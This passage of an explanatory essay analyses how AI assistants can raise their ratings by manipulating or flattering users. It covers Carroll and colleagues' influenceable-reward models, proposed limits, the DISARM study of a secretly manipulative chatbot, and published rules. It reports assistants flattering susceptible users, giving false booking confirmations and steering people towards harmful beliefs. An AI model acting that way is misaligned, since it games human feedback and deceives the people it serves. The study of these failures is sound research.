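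Physical safeguards have no obvious equivalent either. An assistant shares no physical space with its user, and engineers have a formula for when a collision becomes unavoidable but not for when encouragement becomes harmful. Confidence checks, which respond to unexpected behaviour, would also miss the worst cases, because the policy has learned to predict that a gullible user will approve of bad advice.

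Privacy makes these cases harder for outsiders to find. When a robotaxi makes an illegal turn, pedestrians can film it and police can stop it. Usually only the user sees a chatbot's conversation, and that user may have given the response a thumbs-up. OpenAI realised within days that its April update had gone wrong, but that update had noticeably changed the model's behaviour for users in general. A model that flattered only a few susceptible people would probably have drawn far fewer complaints.

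Robotaxis also use one policy with many people, but a car usually observes another driver for only a few seconds. An assistant may have pages of someone's writing and a memory of earlier conversations, so a single policy can behave very differently with different users. Its mistakes can also affect many people. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update. Two percent of those users would have been 10 million people, although the 2% in Williams and colleagues' experiment was an assumption rather than an estimate of how many people are vulnerable.

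## Limits on how an assistant may influence its user

An assistant can raise its ratings by giving better replies or by changing what its users want. Training with a single fixed reward cannot distinguish between the two, and assistance games exclude the second by assuming that the person's goal never changes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what an assistant should aim for when its behaviour can change the preferences people use to judge it. They compared eight aims and found that each either leads to unwanted influence or is too restrictive.

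### Wants that change with the assistant's behaviour

Their model is a *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of situations, actions, the chance that each action leads to each next situation, and a reward. The dynamic version adds a variable θ for everything that affects how a person judges what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's action can change θ along with the situation:

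$$(x^{t+1}, \theta^{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid x^t, \theta^t, u_R^t), \qquad \text{reward } R_{\theta}(x^t, u_R^t, x^{t+1})$$

The same event can therefore have several scores, one for each θ that the person might come to have.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards she asks it for fast food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Suppose that each day's behaviour has these invented scores:

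| Assistant's behaviour | Score from a worried Alice | Score from a relaxed Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages healthy eating | +1 | −2 |
| Reassures her about fast food | −2 | +3 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

Alice starts out worried. Encouragement keeps her worried, while reassurance makes her relaxed from the next day on. Over three days, which policy is better depends on whether the worried Alice or the relaxed Alice does the scoring.

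| Whose wants count | Objective | Encourage every day | Reassure every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice at the start | $\sum_t R_{\theta^0}$ | 3 | −6 |
| Alice on each day | $\sum_t R_{\theta^t}$ | 3 | −2 + 3 + 3 = 4 |
| Alice at the end | $\sum_t R_{\theta^H}$ | 3 | 9 |

### Initial, current and final wants

Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble the middle row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reassuring Alice loses 2 points on the first day and gains 3 on every later one, so it beats encouragement if the assistant plans at least three days ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person whose wants can change irreversibly. If the new wants allow a higher long-run average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change.

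A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but erodes the user's trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. This problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Judging the assistant by what the user wants at the end gives it even more freedom to influence them. Reassuring Alice then scores higher after a single day, by 3 to 1, because the relaxed Alice also scores the day that made her relaxed. Carroll and colleagues argue that the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, since raters compare replies after reading them. A reply can win by flattering the rater or hiding information.

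An assistant that serves Alice's initial wants gives her the help she asked for, but it also prevents her from changing her mind. If she had started out relaxed and later become worried for good reasons, the assistant would try to talk her out of her worry. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns what a man called Charlie likes at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, so it keeps encouraging them even if he would have come to question them.

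Serving a user's initial wants can even change those wants. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves the ambition persuades him to write, then keeps pressing him to continue when he is miserable.

The numbers alone cannot show which Alice should do the scoring. Suppose her worry comes from an eating disorder and a good therapist would try to ease it. The scores in the table could be the same, but reassurance would now look like help. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story behind one of their examples. They also assume the designer knows all of a person's possible wants and how they change, so better data would not remove the need for somebody to decide which changes are legitimate.

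The paper's own proposal is meant to avoid that decision. It accepts a policy only if every version of the person that could arise rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Alice's case, the relaxed version vetoes encouragement and the worried version vetoes reassurance. No mix of the two satisfies both, because the worried Alice wants at least two days of encouragement for each day of reassurance and the relaxed Alice accepts at most one and a half, so the assistant must do nothing. The paper acknowledges that the rule is very conservative, and suggests that when no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

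### Penalising changes in what people want

A less drastic limit lets the assistant serve current wants but charges it for changing them. Micah Carroll and others proposed this for recommender systems in 2022 and tested it on simulated users. In a simple form, the objective is

$$\sum_t \Big[R_{\theta^t}(x^t, u_R^t, x^{t+1}) - \lambda\, d(\theta^t, \hat{\theta}^t)\Big]$$

where $\hat{\theta}^t$ is what the person would have wanted at that time without the system's influence, d measures the difference, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

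If Alice would otherwise have stayed worried, reassurance changes what she wants on the second and third days. With a penalty of λ for each of those days, reassurance is worth 4 − 2λ, so encouragement scores higher once λ is above 0.5. For an assistant that plans 30 days ahead, reassurance earns 85 points before penalties and encouragement earns 30, so λ must be above about 1.9 for encouragement to score higher. A designer who tuned the penalty on short conversations could therefore find it too small over a month.

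The larger objection is that the penalty applies to any departure from a baseline of what would have happened anyway, whether the change is good or bad. It treats a French teacher who gets a pupil to enjoy novels like a video feed that gets someone to enjoy conspiracy theories, because both change what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues criticise this whole family of methods for giving up improvements that people would not have reached alone. The baseline is also hard to estimate for someone who already consults an assistant every day, since there may be no recent record of that person without one.

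### Removing the incentive that runs through the user

*Path-specific objectives*, another idea from 2022, leave the assistant free to affect people's wants but give it no credit for doing so. The designer marks part of the user's state as off limits and scores each action as if that part had developed without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues group this approach with the recommender work, and write the objective they share as

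$$\sum_t \sum_{\theta} P(\theta^t = \theta \mid \text{no action})\; R_{\theta}(x^t, u_R^t, x^{t+1})$$

If Alice would have stayed worried, three days of reassurance score −6, however much the relaxed Alice enjoys them, so the assistant gains nothing by relaxing her. This objective differs from a penalty because the assistant also loses nothing if a useful reply happens to change what she wants. Fisac and colleagues similarly left the influence term out of their car's calculations.

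This can go wrong, as it does with the would-be poet. He would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the objective still rewards pushing him into a life he dislikes. For a language assistant, deciding what to mark as off limits is a further problem, because a good explanation helps by changing what the user believes. If the designer puts beliefs off limits, the assistant gets no reward for helping someone understand, but otherwise it can gain by deceiving people. A formula can't distinguish informing someone from misleading them unless it also represents what is true.

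The main evidence on these objectives comes from small worked examples. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users.

### Rating replies after the consequences

In 2025, researchers proposed *hindsight feedback* for language models, in which people rate a reply only after seeing its real or simulated consequences. This suits cases where a user approves of a reply because they lack a fact. For instance, users would not have approved of the false booking confirmations in Williams and colleagues' experiments if they had rated them after trying to travel.

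Waiting for feedback doesn't help when the reply has changed the user's standards, because the user then judges the reply by what they want afterwards. If the assistant's reassurance has made Alice relaxed about fast food, she will look back on it with gratitude, and hindsight feedback would count that as success. Hindsight feedback also misses consequences that never reach the user, as can happen after bad advice about a quarrel. A simulation can supply these consequences, but only if its designers thought to include them.

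Hindsight feedback is therefore a good remedy for false confirmations and bad product advice, and a poor one for flattery or dependence.

### Showing users when a reply is steering them

The limits described so far all change the assistant's aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested whether an interface can help people resist an assistant whose aim is already bad. The researchers recruited 488 people in the United States who wanted advice on topics they felt unsure about, such as managing money. Everyone talked to the same kind of assistant, secretly instructed to steer them towards a harmful belief. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, these participants also saw a small tag on each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and explained how it might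 work and what hidden aim it might serve.

| | Without disclosures | With disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the harmful belief (0–100 scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Increase in confidence in that rating (0–100 scale) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| "Had good intentions" (1–7) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Advice seemed biased (1–7) | 4.3 | 5.6 |

The disclosures cut the shift by 78%, and after adjustment for topic the difference was between 8 and 16 points (95% confidence interval). This is strong evidence that the whole package protected people in a single conversation, but it is less clear which part did so. The group without disclosures got no warning, so the opening notice alone might account for much of the effect. The study also did not include an honest assistant for comparison. If people discounted everything the chatbot said after seeing the notice, the same interface could make them ignore good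 advice.

About 40% of the messages from people who received disclosures showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the assistant's motives. People who resisted mostly argued with its advice, asked for specifics or declined suggestions. The researchers worry that an interface with these disclosures could become a "protective honeypot", which keeps people talking to a manipulative system because they feel safe.

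The most serious obstacle is that the tags came from the assistant itself. Before each reply, the assistant had to choose a tactic and a hidden aim, which the interface then displayed. The researchers first tried to detect tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model's labels barely matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11). An assistant that has picked up manipulative habits from users' ratings may have no such plan to display, and a company that manipulates on purpose would not show users the plan.

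### What the published rules allow

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values as the basis of the new version. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

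The revised Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), addresses predictions about users. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. If it expects someone to regret sending an angry email, it can raise that possibility. But a prediction of someone's choice does not count as their choice, so the model can use it as a reason to ask a question but not to act on the expected answer. Newsroom America adds that the model may use past conversations to infer what someone intends, but should not take a side merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. The user or developer has to ask for that.

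OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already contained a red line against using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that the red lines have not changed. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about hard cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, emphasises character and judgement over rules. It allows Claude to influence beliefs by giving evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and by appealing to emotions or self-interest where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, and treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them. Claude may therefore use predictions about a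 user to choose arguments that matter to them, but not to find weaknesses to exploit. This is difficult to apply because the model has to judge its own conduct, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot nearly always reasoned that its harmful advice was good for the user.

The EU AI Act sets a much higher threshold. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour, if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Neither ban restricts predictions as such, so an assistant may use them to steer people in ways that do no significant harm. But unlike the two companies' documents,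 the Act lets outside authorities impose fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

### A student who responds to guilt

Suppose a student asks an assistant for help with a plan to study every evening. The assistant estimates that the student will study on 40% of evenings if it sends no message, 60% if it honestly explains how a missed session affects the plan, and 80% if it sends a message that makes them feel guilty. When the student makes the plan on Sunday, they value each session at 10, but on a tired evening they value it at 4. They value feeling guilty at -1 in both cases. After months of guilt-inducing messages, the student might no longer mind the guilt and value every session at 10, even on tired evenings.

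| Whose wants count | No message | Honest explanation | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student on Sunday | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Student on a tired evening | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Student after months of guilt | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Guilt scores higher whenever a session is worth more than 5. Judging by initial wants therefore favours guilt here, although it protected Alice from the assistant's pressure. The student asked for help with studying, but a score based on that goal alone leaves out whether they agreed to the method. Judging by final wants favours guilt even more strongly. The rule that every version of the student must prefer the assistant to no message permits both kinds of message, because it compares each with doing nothing rather than with the best honest alternative.

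The other limits also give mixed results. A penalty for changing the student's wants would discourage the assistant from making the student feel guilty for months, but it would equally discourage helping them enjoy the subject. Under a path-specific objective, the assistant would score each message by what the student wanted on the tired evening and choose the honest explanation, but only because 4 happens to be below 5. A student who has passed the exam may approve of the guilt in hindsight, especially if they have stopped noticing it. A tag identifying the guilt would at least let the student object to it or ask for more.

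Under the EU Act, such messages would probably be legal unless they were likely to do the student significant harm. The companies' rules are stricter, but how they apply depends on the message. "You told me on Sunday that you'd be annoyed with yourself if you skipped this" may well cause guilt, but it is true and concerns the student's own goal. "Your parents would be so disappointed" is made up if the assistant knows nothing about the parents. Anthropic's standard that appeals be accurate and relevant distinguishes these two messages better than a ban on emotional language would.

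The student's permission also matters. A student who asks for a strict coach has chosen the pressure and can withdraw the request. If an assistant only predicts that strictness will work, it does not have that permission, and under OpenAI's revised rules it should ask.

The assistant could use its knowledge of the student in three different ways. *Predicting the response* means estimating how likely the student is to study after each message. This is harmless in itself, and the assistant needs it in order to notice that guilt works and avoid it. *Adjusting an explanation* means using what it knows about the student to make true reasons easier to grasp, for instance by showing the missed session on a calendar instead of describing it. *Selecting for effect* means sending whichever message makes studying most likely:

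$$y^* = \arg\max_{y}\ P(\text{student studies} \mid y)$$

Here the message's truth and the student's understanding matter only insofar as they raise that probability, so the assistant chooses guilt, at 80%, over the alternative, at 60%. An assistant that adjusts an explanation also chooses words for their effect, but it does so to help the student understand, and the student is still free to decide to sleep tonight instead.

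Rules about individual messages do not stop training from selecting for tactics that work on users. If a developer rewards the assistant for every completed session, training makes it more likely to use guilt on the students who respond to it. To prevent this, the developer has to change the reward, for example by scoring whether the explanation was true and whether the student understood it, but not whether the student then studied.
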